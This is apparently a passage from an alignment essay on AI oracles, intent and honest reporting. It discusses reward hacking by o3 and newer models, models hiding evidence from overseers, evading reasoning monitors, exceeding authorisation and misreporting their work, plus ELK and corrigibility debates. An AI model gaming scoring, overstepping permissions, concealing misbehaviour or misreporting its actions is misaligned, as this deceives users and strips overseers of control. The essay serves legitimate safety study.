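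If this view is right, a test would find a system that describes the user's wishes correctly but acts against them, even if nobody wrote a bad goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a much stronger version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that training favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems do better on many measures, but that developers can't choose which goals. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. Their descendants then invented sweeteners that supply none. Similarly, an AI might develop tastes that went along with good behaviour in training but make it behave differently once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's goals are extremely unlikely to match human values.

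Several reviewers thought the book didn't establish this. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that it fails to make an evidence-based case, and Clara Collier complained in *Asterisk* that it doesn't fully explain its premises. The comparison with evolution fits language models poorly in one respect. No early human could have wanted to spread her genes, because she didn't know genes existed. A language model has already learned the concept of what a user means before developers start rewarding it for being helpful, so training can build a motive on that concept. That makes the intended motive more likely than the comparison suggests, but it doesn't show how likely.

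### What o3 said about its own conduct

Researchers can separate understanding from motivation by asking a model whether an act fits the user's intention and also observing whether the model does it.

| The model's verdict on an act | What the model does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| It fits what the user wanted (the user disagrees) | Does it | The model misunderstood |
| It doesn't fit | Does it | The verdict isn't controlling the behaviour |
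| It doesn't fit | Avoids it | The verdict may be controlling the behaviour, or the model may have noticed the test |

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models sometimes got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking, instead of doing the work. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was told to write a very fast program. Its code instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and tampered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

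When METR asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its reward hacking was what the user wanted. So o3 belongs in either the first or second row of the table, depending on the task.

METR also varied the instructions, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

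The people who tried METR's tasks earned more money for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. This makes it harder to argue that the instructions were unclear, though people can also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one research task. In the set that included this research task, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted o3 to try. METR thinks it probably missed some cases. Most users never show an assistant the code that will mark its work, so these results can't be used to estimate how often an assistant ignores what an ordinary user wants.

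### Does the verdict play any part in the act?

METR asked o3 for its verdict after it had produced the plan, so the answer doesn't show that o3 knew it was cheating at the time. A model can judge correctly when asked without having used that judgement earlier. Similarly, a person who eats a whole packet of biscuits while reading may sincerely say that he had meant to stop at two, because being asked reminded him of an intention he wasn't thinking about while he ate.

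o3's private reasoning gives some evidence about this. METR built an automatic detector for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past requests. OpenAI then shared the 15 cases that the detector rated most suspicious and 10 random ones from the rest. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking, in much the same terms as o3's visible output. So o3 was planning the exploit explicitly. This doesn't prove that o3 considered that the user would object and went ahead anyway. The ten answers of "no" suggest that it did, but they can't prove it either.

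Instructing o3 not to cheat barely helped. If it had simply not thought about what the user wanted, a reminder should have worked, so this is further evidence for Ngo's explanation. A third possibility is that o3 treated the tasks as puzzles in which loopholes were allowed. METR takes this seriously, especially for tasks that call for hacking skills, although an instruction not to cheat should have made clear that loopholes weren't allowed.

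A smaller experiment, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, tested five models on adapted versions of METR's tasks and some others. o3 cheated by far the most, often when the instructions forbade it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the company's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newest and most capable models did not all change in the same direction, as they should have if a better grasp of instructions automatically made behaviour better or worse. The difference probably comes from how each company trained its models. Small changes in wording also changed the results, and another language model judged the responses, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

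Barnett's proposal suggests a practical use for o3's honesty. A surrounding program could ask the model METR's question before each action and block the action if the answer was "no". This check would have blocked o3's plan for the fast program all ten times. It is close to the one Loosemore wanted, and it works even if the model has no motive to act on its own answer, because the surrounding program enforces it. But it would not have blocked the cheating that o3 described as what the user wanted.

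Developers could also use the verdicts in training, by penalising a model whenever a second model judges that the first has cheated. METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the judge can't detect, and cites OpenAI research in which that happened. METR thinks it would be safer, though more work, to fix the scoring program each time somebody finds an exploit, so that cheating no longer raises the model's score.

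### Newer models in 2026

The problem hasn't gone away as models have improved. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally reports the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

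| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure | about 11 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable, but they differ greatly depending on whether success means satisfying a task's scoring rule or doing what its designers meant. A developer who looked only at scores would think the model could handle tasks more than 20 times as long as it can when it follows the rules.

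METR was measuring ability and didn't report asking Sol to judge its own acts, so this doesn't repeat the o3 test. METR does mention incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A system that hides something from people presumably has some representation of what they would object to, so these incidents fit Ngo's account better than they fit a simple misunderstanding. However, METR gives no details that would let a reader check. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

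In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short in tests of whether it follows human intent. It carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also deceived people more than its predecessor did, at times misreporting what it had or hadn't done.

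OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the same model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Finishing a task can conflict with staying within authorisation. Suppose you ask an assistant to book a train, and the booking site rejects your card. A lazy assistant gives up, and an overeager one pays with your employer's card, using a number it found in your email. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still respect its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

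None of these reports shows whether GPT-6.1 Astra could have said that it was exceeding its permission. If it would have called the employer's card off limits but used it anyway, its motives were at fault. But it may have taken "book the train" as permission to use any card it could find, a misunderstanding that clearer instructions or better training on permissions might fix. Its inaccurate reports about its own actions are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since few users want a false account of what their assistant did. However, a model can also lose track of its own work, and the press reports don't describe how OpenAI ruled that out.

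OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading people who monitored its reasoning. That weakens the method METR used on o3, which relied on the model writing down what it was doing.

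### From agents to systems that only answer

Most of this evidence comes from agents, which can tamper with a scoring program or charge a card. An oracle only answers questions, so if it recommends paying with the employer's card, the user can refuse.

The failures in reporting do apply to a question-answering AI, because a report is an answer. Suppose you ask an assistant, "Is the website ready?" and it replies that it has finished all the pages, without mentioning that the payment form doesn't work. You will conclude that customers can pay, just as Grice's driver concluded that the garage was open. If the system has a record of the fault and would answer yes if asked whether you'd want to hear about it, a better understanding of your question won't fix the answer.

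The cause of o3's behaviour may also affect question-answering systems. METR expects something like reward hacking wherever developers train a model by reward, even when a person does the scoring, because the model can learn to convince that person instead of doing what the user wanted. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o learned in roughly this way from users' clicks. But a system trained like the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would never receive such a reward, so o3's behaviour is weak evidence of how that system would behave.

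Researchers could run METR's test on a system that only answers questions. They would show it a question, such as the one about the hay-fever tablets, with several true replies, and ask which would best serve the person asking. In a separate conversation, they would ask it the question directly. If it picked the reply with the warning about driving but left the warning out of its own answer, it would have failed to act on its own judgment of which reply was best. If it left the warning out of its answer and also picked a reply without it, it would need a better understanding of the person. The researchers would have to disguise the test, because a model that recognised it might answer better than it usually does.

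### What would count for each side

Barnett's case would be stronger if a language model's judgments stayed sound when another system searched very hard for plans that the model rates highly. Researchers could test this by having people spend weeks examining the top-rated plans. If the plans were good, Soares would be wrong about how quickly small flaws grow. If people hated many of the plans once they understood them, the model's answers would be a poor specification, however sensible they sound in conversation. But researchers would learn nothing about the most worrying plans, which are the ones that the examiners couldn't assess either.

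The forum member VojtaKovarik accepted that current language models do care about our preferences, but said the question was whether powerful ones would do so robustly. He said he would change his mind if he saw a model that people couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without a separate filter on its inputs or outputs. Soares didn't expect the models then in development, if trained only on text written before 1990, to come up with the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since proposed for giving a superintelligence good goals. He admitted that this test bears only loosely on whether a model could serve as the specification.

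METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, even though this would seem to favour the optimists, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. What OpenAI found about GPT-6.2 Astra gives good reason for this worry. But if pessimists take frequent cheating as evidence of bad motives and rare cheating as evidence that models hide them, no ordinary test result could count against their view. They would have to say in advance how else an honest model should differ from a well-disguised one. METR thinks outsiders can't tell the two apart by testing a finished model before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

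## How much understanding of human desires is enough

Suppose a city has about 40 traffic deaths a year, and its council asks an oracle, "How can our city cut traffic deaths by half?" Lower speed limits might do it. So might closing the centre to cars, or taking away the licence of everyone under 25 or over 75. Many countries count a road death only if the victim dies within 30 days of the crash, so hospitals might also halve the official figure, without saving anyone, by keeping the worst-injured people on life support until day 31.

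Any council that understood the life-support plan would reject it, but might argue about the others for years. Alignment writers disagree about how much the oracle must understand about people to give a good answer. The table lists five of their views.

| What the system has to understand | What it needs to know for the traffic question | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all human values | How much time, money and freedom a saved life is worth to everyone affected | Very little, if anyone could build it |
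| What the asker wants, plus a few things nearly everybody wants | That the council wants people to live, and wants to hear about drawbacks | A drawback that it doesn't recognise as one |
| Plain facts, in words the asker understands | Who would die, be hurt or lose out under each plan | Anything nobody asks about |
| What people would approve of | How residents would react to each plan | That a reaction rests on a mistake |
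| One narrow subject, or one carefully worded question | How speeds and road layouts affect crashes | Effects outside the subject or the wording |

### Nearly all human values

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take a machine with general, human-level intelligence. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky applied this idea to values. He claimed that an oracle is FAI-complete (FAI stands for Friendly AI) if people can ask it for the code of an AI that never acts wrongly. He presumably meant an oracle that would answer correctly. To pick the right code out of all possible programs, the oracle needs a standard for what is right. Its builders would therefore have to solve the problem they hoped to hand over to it. Yudkowsky also asked why an oracle that knows which questions people should ask would need people to ask them.

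LessWrong's wiki reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An oracle with goals could greatly change the world through its answers alone, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone who could specify human values well enough to ensure this could build a Friendly AI instead.

The wiki discusses systems without goals separately. It says that an adviser's task, working out what people ought to do, is still Friendly-AI-complete. It doesn't say this about a question-answerer, which gathers data and answers a particular question, but it warns that the two may be hard to tell apart. An oracle can answer "How many people would die each year if we lowered the limit to 30 km/h?" with only a prediction. To answer the council's question, "How can our city cut traffic deaths by half?", it also has to decide which of several workable plans to put first. If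 it starts with the ban on older drivers, it is in effect giving the council advice.

Yudkowsky's claim concerns one extremely hard question, and it doesn't follow that easier ones require as much understanding of human desires. An oracle could answer "I don't know" to the question about the perfect AI and still be very useful to a traffic engineer. The council only needs a plan that it would be glad to have adopted, even if it isn't the best possible one.

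His answer to this concerns what happens after the oracle replies. He worries about people using powers they could never have invented, and asks whether the oracle would care about the consequences enough "to warn you if anything of value is lost". An oracle with human values would give that warning. He wrote in the comments that he reconsiders every year or so how much safety an oracle would add, because Bostrom thinks the idea may be important. But he thought the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work.

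This reply is strong for a plan that nobody on the council could understand, such as putting a new chemical in the water supply to make drivers more careful. It is much weaker for a speed limit, because a council can review the effects on journey times, noise, shops and ambulances in an afternoon. So the further an answer goes beyond what the asker can check, the more the oracle seems to need to understand about human values.

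### The asker's intention and a few dependable facts

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, asks for much less understanding of human desires. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In his example, an AI thinks that its user likes apples and goes to buy some, but she prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it is trying to get her what she wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. Knowing her better would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano separates this from the problem of working out what is right, which he thinks is less urgent and probably needs very different methods.

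An oracle of this kind might wrongly predict that the council would accept a ban on older drivers. It would suggest the ban, then drop the idea when the council objected. It would also decide whether to ask first, based on how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Christiano admits that it could also misjudge whether to ask.

His earlier essay *Corrigibility* (2017) explains why an AI that is often wrong about people could still be safe. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He thinks an AI doesn't need to understand a person very accurately to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. An oracle could be badly wrong about how the council weighs lives against congestion and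 still know that the council would hate to be fooled by the life-support plan.

Christiano also expects such a system to improve, because even an AI that knows only roughly what you want can tell that you want it to understand you better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's picture of the council's wishes is off by 20 points, and that each new version corrects half of the error but adds 2 points of its own. The error then goes from 20 to 12, 8 and 6, and settles at 4. Without the corrections, it would go to 22, 24 and 26 and keep growing. Christiano compares the case with corrections to walking along the bottom of a ravine, and the case without them to walking on a balance beam.

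He contrasts this with an AI that has its own copy of your values and accepts correction only because that serves those values. If the copy is slightly wrong, the AI has a reason to resist you as soon as it notices the difference.

Yudkowsky objected that these facts about people seem easy to predict only because we are people. Christiano replied that judging whether a given plan would mislead somebody is much easier for an AI than inventing a misleading plan. An AI clever enough to deceive the council should therefore be able to tell that it is doing so. Yudkowsky also argued that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to write down and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weak might reinterpret the idea once it became more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to be part of how the AI reasons rather than a principle it could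 reconsider. He concedes that learned reasoning can break down in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility learned in this way does not protect against this.

Both replies depend on the word "trying". Predicting that users would object isn't enough, since OpenAI's o3 could say that users wouldn't want it to cheat and still cheated.

An oracle that knows people don't want to be misled may still not know which omissions would mislead them. Suppose lower speed limits in the city would send lorries onto a country road outside it, where six more people would die each year. The council's own count would still fall to 20, because it covers only the city. Leaving out the extra deaths would mislead the council if it cares about people in the next district, but the oracle can't tell whether it does just from knowing that people dislike being deceived. Christiano could reply that an oracle in doubt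 should mention the country road or ask. That works only for omissions the oracle suspects might matter.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi formalizes a similar short list. The agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing its task. The scores have a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a lie, as it could in a weighted sum. Nayebi's proofs concern a game in which a person can switch the agent off. In a real city, somebody would still have to decide which omissions count as untruthful.

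### Plain facts, with the hard judgements left to people

The council could instead ask only about facts and make every judgement itself. The best-known version of this approach is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

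The AI's predictor must contain information about the tampering in some form, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show. ARC wants to train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to use the predictor's information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The trainers can mark the reporter's answers only in cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two very different reporters would get full marks on those cases. One, a direct translator, puts the predictor's information about what happened into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, so its answers differ from the direct translator's only when the footage would mislead people.

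The same thing could happen with traffic deaths if the people marking the answers see only official figures. Suppose the council asks how many people will die next year under each plan:

| Plan | People who will die | Deaths in the official figures | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the worst junctions | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Lower speed limits | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
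| Keep victims alive until day 31 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

If training includes only plans like the first two, the two reporters get the same score. Mistakes in marking give the human simulator a higher score because it copies them. If people mark 10,000 answers and get three wrong, the direct translator scores 9,997 and the human simulator scores 10,000.

#### Leaving "what do we want?" for later

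ARC's reporter needs to know very little about human desires. It only has to answer questions that already make sense to the person asking and have an unambiguous answer for somebody who knew what was going on. But it does need to know what people mean by their words. For example, ARC discusses overseers who believe that "miasma", or bad air, causes flu. If ten people catch flu at a party, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that the word describes. If somebody poisoned the guests, the AI should say that it wasn't miasma.

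Christiano and his co-authors think such answers may be enough to make powerful AI safe. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. The report sketches how this could guide an AI's choices. You look at the versions of yourself that might exist tomorrow, ask factual questions about what happened to each, and pick the one you would most like to hand your decisions to. If one missed a meal and another didn't, you might pick the one who ate. That version then picks a later version, who picks another, and so on. The AI chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

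Each person in this chain could make a small mistake, and the mistakes could add up. ARC replies that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices already shape who they become.

A harder problem is that someone could change your values without your noticing. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advert, and five years later you devote your life to making paperclips. You couldn't detect this by asking factual questions, because nothing you would recognise as harm happened. ARC proposes comparing you with the versions of yourself who saw other adverts. You had no reason in advance to prefer one advert to another, and nearly all of those versions think the paperclips are a bad idea, so the AI should distrust the version who likes them.

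But the majority of your possible selves can be wrong. Suppose most breathable gas mixtures would slowly drive people mad. Comparing the possible versions of yourself would then make madness look like the normal result of careful thought. ARC's answer is that the AI should favour conditions like the ones people are adapted to. To do that, it has to know something about what people need in order to think well, so the plan still requires some understanding of people, even though it seemed to avoid this.

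The council could leave the judgement until later by trying the lower speed limit for two years and letting the next council decide whether to keep it. The reporter would supply the facts about deaths, ambulances and journey times, but wouldn't mention the country road unless somebody asked.

#### Can anyone train an honest reporter?

The 2021 report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a competition. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. ARC's announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, meaning that for every training method the researchers had thought of, they could describe a situation in which it would fail.

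In the later paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell which answers were correct. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. For example, if the score were 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.45 in untruthful ones, the probe would raise the lower score to about 0.90, or 0.83 on the harder questions. The models evidently still contained the right answers. But the researchers had planted the mistakes and knew the right answers, and the council wouldn't know them.

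A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) suggests that looking inside the AI may be necessary. The paper gives the example of an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer marks its answers and is always right about the training examples. The AI could learn to judge the code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to see. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method can guarantee an honest system if the method rewards only behaviour and does not favour some equally capable systems over others. If the engineer makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, a sufficiently capable AI will predict the engineer instead of judging the code.

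When the engineer makes no mistakes, the theorem proves that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. It also assumes that the AI and its developers use the same concepts and that every question is unambiguous. An AI could therefore understand the council's question perfectly and still report what the council would believe.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a supervisor with limited time who sees only a model's text can't distinguish an honest model from one that makes up plausible answers. The paper recommends also showing the supervisor signals from the model's computation, such as how uncertain it was about each word, because ordinary training gives the model no independent control over these signals.

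Bengio and colleagues try to address the human simulator problem through the training data. Most human writing appears in that data as a record that somebody made a claim, so "a council member would say that 20 people died" and "20 people died" are different statements with different probabilities. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems of this kind. But their theorem covers only training that doesn't favour the honest system, and Bengio's team sorts the data to favour it, though nobody can yet test whether the sorting works.

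### A model of what people would approve of

Eric Drexler proposed another source of guidance in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services that each do a particular kind of task, including developing new services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates this with a future Google Translate that catches subtleties even native speakers miss but still does nothing except translate.

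A service that plans a city's roads affects people more directly than a translator does. Drexler suggests that such services should be guided by concrete human goals and informed by strong predictive models of human approval and disapproval. In the council's case, one service could produce traffic plans while a separate model predicted how residents would react to each. The model would predict outrage at the life-support plan without needing values of its own or a theory of why people object.

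An approval model is meant to predict what people would think. ARC fears that a reporter will do this unintentionally, acting as a human simulator, and so fail when asked a question such as how many people will die.

Approval depends on what people know. Suppose 70% of residents approve of closing the centre to cars after reading a one-page summary, but only 45% do after learning that ambulances would take two minutes longer. A model trained on reactions to summaries would predict 70%, which is correct for people who have read only the summary. If the planning service then searched for the plan with the highest predicted approval, it would tend to find ones whose drawbacks don't appear in a summary.

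A model can also predict approval accurately and still favour an unfair plan. Suppose a plan would take licences away from 10% of residents, who all object, while 80% of the other residents like the idea. Overall approval is 72%, but that does not establish whether the majority may take away other people's licences.

Drexler's division of labour is part of a reply. The service that writes the plans doesn't have to aim for approval. The council can check a plan by asking the model which residents would object and why, and then decide for itself. This gives plans with hidden drawbacks less of an advantage, because nothing in the system searches for the plan people would like best. The council could also ask the model to predict how residents would react after hearing the main facts, although researchers have not yet shown that models can predict informed preferences.

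In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler says the general picture in his earlier report "fits today's reality quite well", even though language models developed very differently from what he had anticipated. Language models make approval models much easier to build because they are trained on an enormous number of people's opinions. They fit his picture of separate services less well, because a single model can now translate, write the traffic plan and predict the reaction to it. Checking the plan is less useful if the planner and the checker tend to miss the same problems.

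### Narrow subjects and careful wording

The least demanding proposal is to give the system a task so narrow that it doesn't need to understand people. The council could use a program that has information only about roads. According to a rule of thumb in road-safety research, deaths vary with roughly the fourth power of average speed, so cutting the average speed by 16% would about halve them (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). A program could calculate this without any information about why people want fewer deaths.

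The program couldn't determine whether the change is worth making. Suppose 300,000 people would each lose three minutes a day. Together they would lose about 5.5 million hours a year, or roughly 31 years for each of the 20 lives saved. Some residents would think this well worth it, and others wouldn't. The program would also miss the six extra deaths on the country road if its designers had entered only the city's streets, a choice that would have decided whose deaths count.

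With a more general oracle, people could try to restrict the question instead. In a 2012 thread called *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong's readers for suggestions. One reader proposed starting each question with "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total), answer the following question". Others wanted to demand proofs that a computer could check, or to mix in questions whose answers they already knew, so that the oracle couldn't tell when they were testing its honesty.

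The energy limit depended on the word "consuming", which was hard to define. Energy is never destroyed, only spread out, so somebody has to decide which energy counts. One reader thought this might be as hard as making the AI Friendly. Another said that 100 kWh might be enough to create a second AI, which could do the work with other energy and bring back the answer. The reader who had suggested the limit doubted that it was so difficult, because an AI with an excellent grasp of English should be able to follow instructions, especially with "be conservative and don't break the law" added.

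This reply assumes that the oracle already understands what people mean, and another proposal in the thread shows how easily that assumption can fail. A reader listed several limits on time, power and space, and suggested asking the oracle which of the listed questions it would answer first. He meant for it to stop at the first limit it reached. Someone else thought the question would be either useless or a source of much trouble. The first reader then realised that the oracle might run every question to the end to see which finished first. He concluded that no question to a powerful oracle is safe until someone has verified how it interprets grammar.

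The objection is right that wording can't replace understanding, because the oracle also has to interpret every added condition. But some limits don't depend on wording. A meter can cut the power after 100 kWh however the oracle interprets "consuming", though it can't stop a second AI running elsewhere.

A carefully worded version of the traffic question might be: "Which changes to speed limits and road layout, costing less than £50 million, would halve the number of people who die of injuries from crashes in this city within five years, without raising the number anywhere else or taking away anyone's licence?" This rules out the life-support plan, the ban on drivers and the country road because somebody on the council thought of each of them. It doesn't mention ambulances, so the oracle could recommend speed bumps on the road to the hospital. The council would probably notice that when it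 read the plan, and could add another condition before building started.
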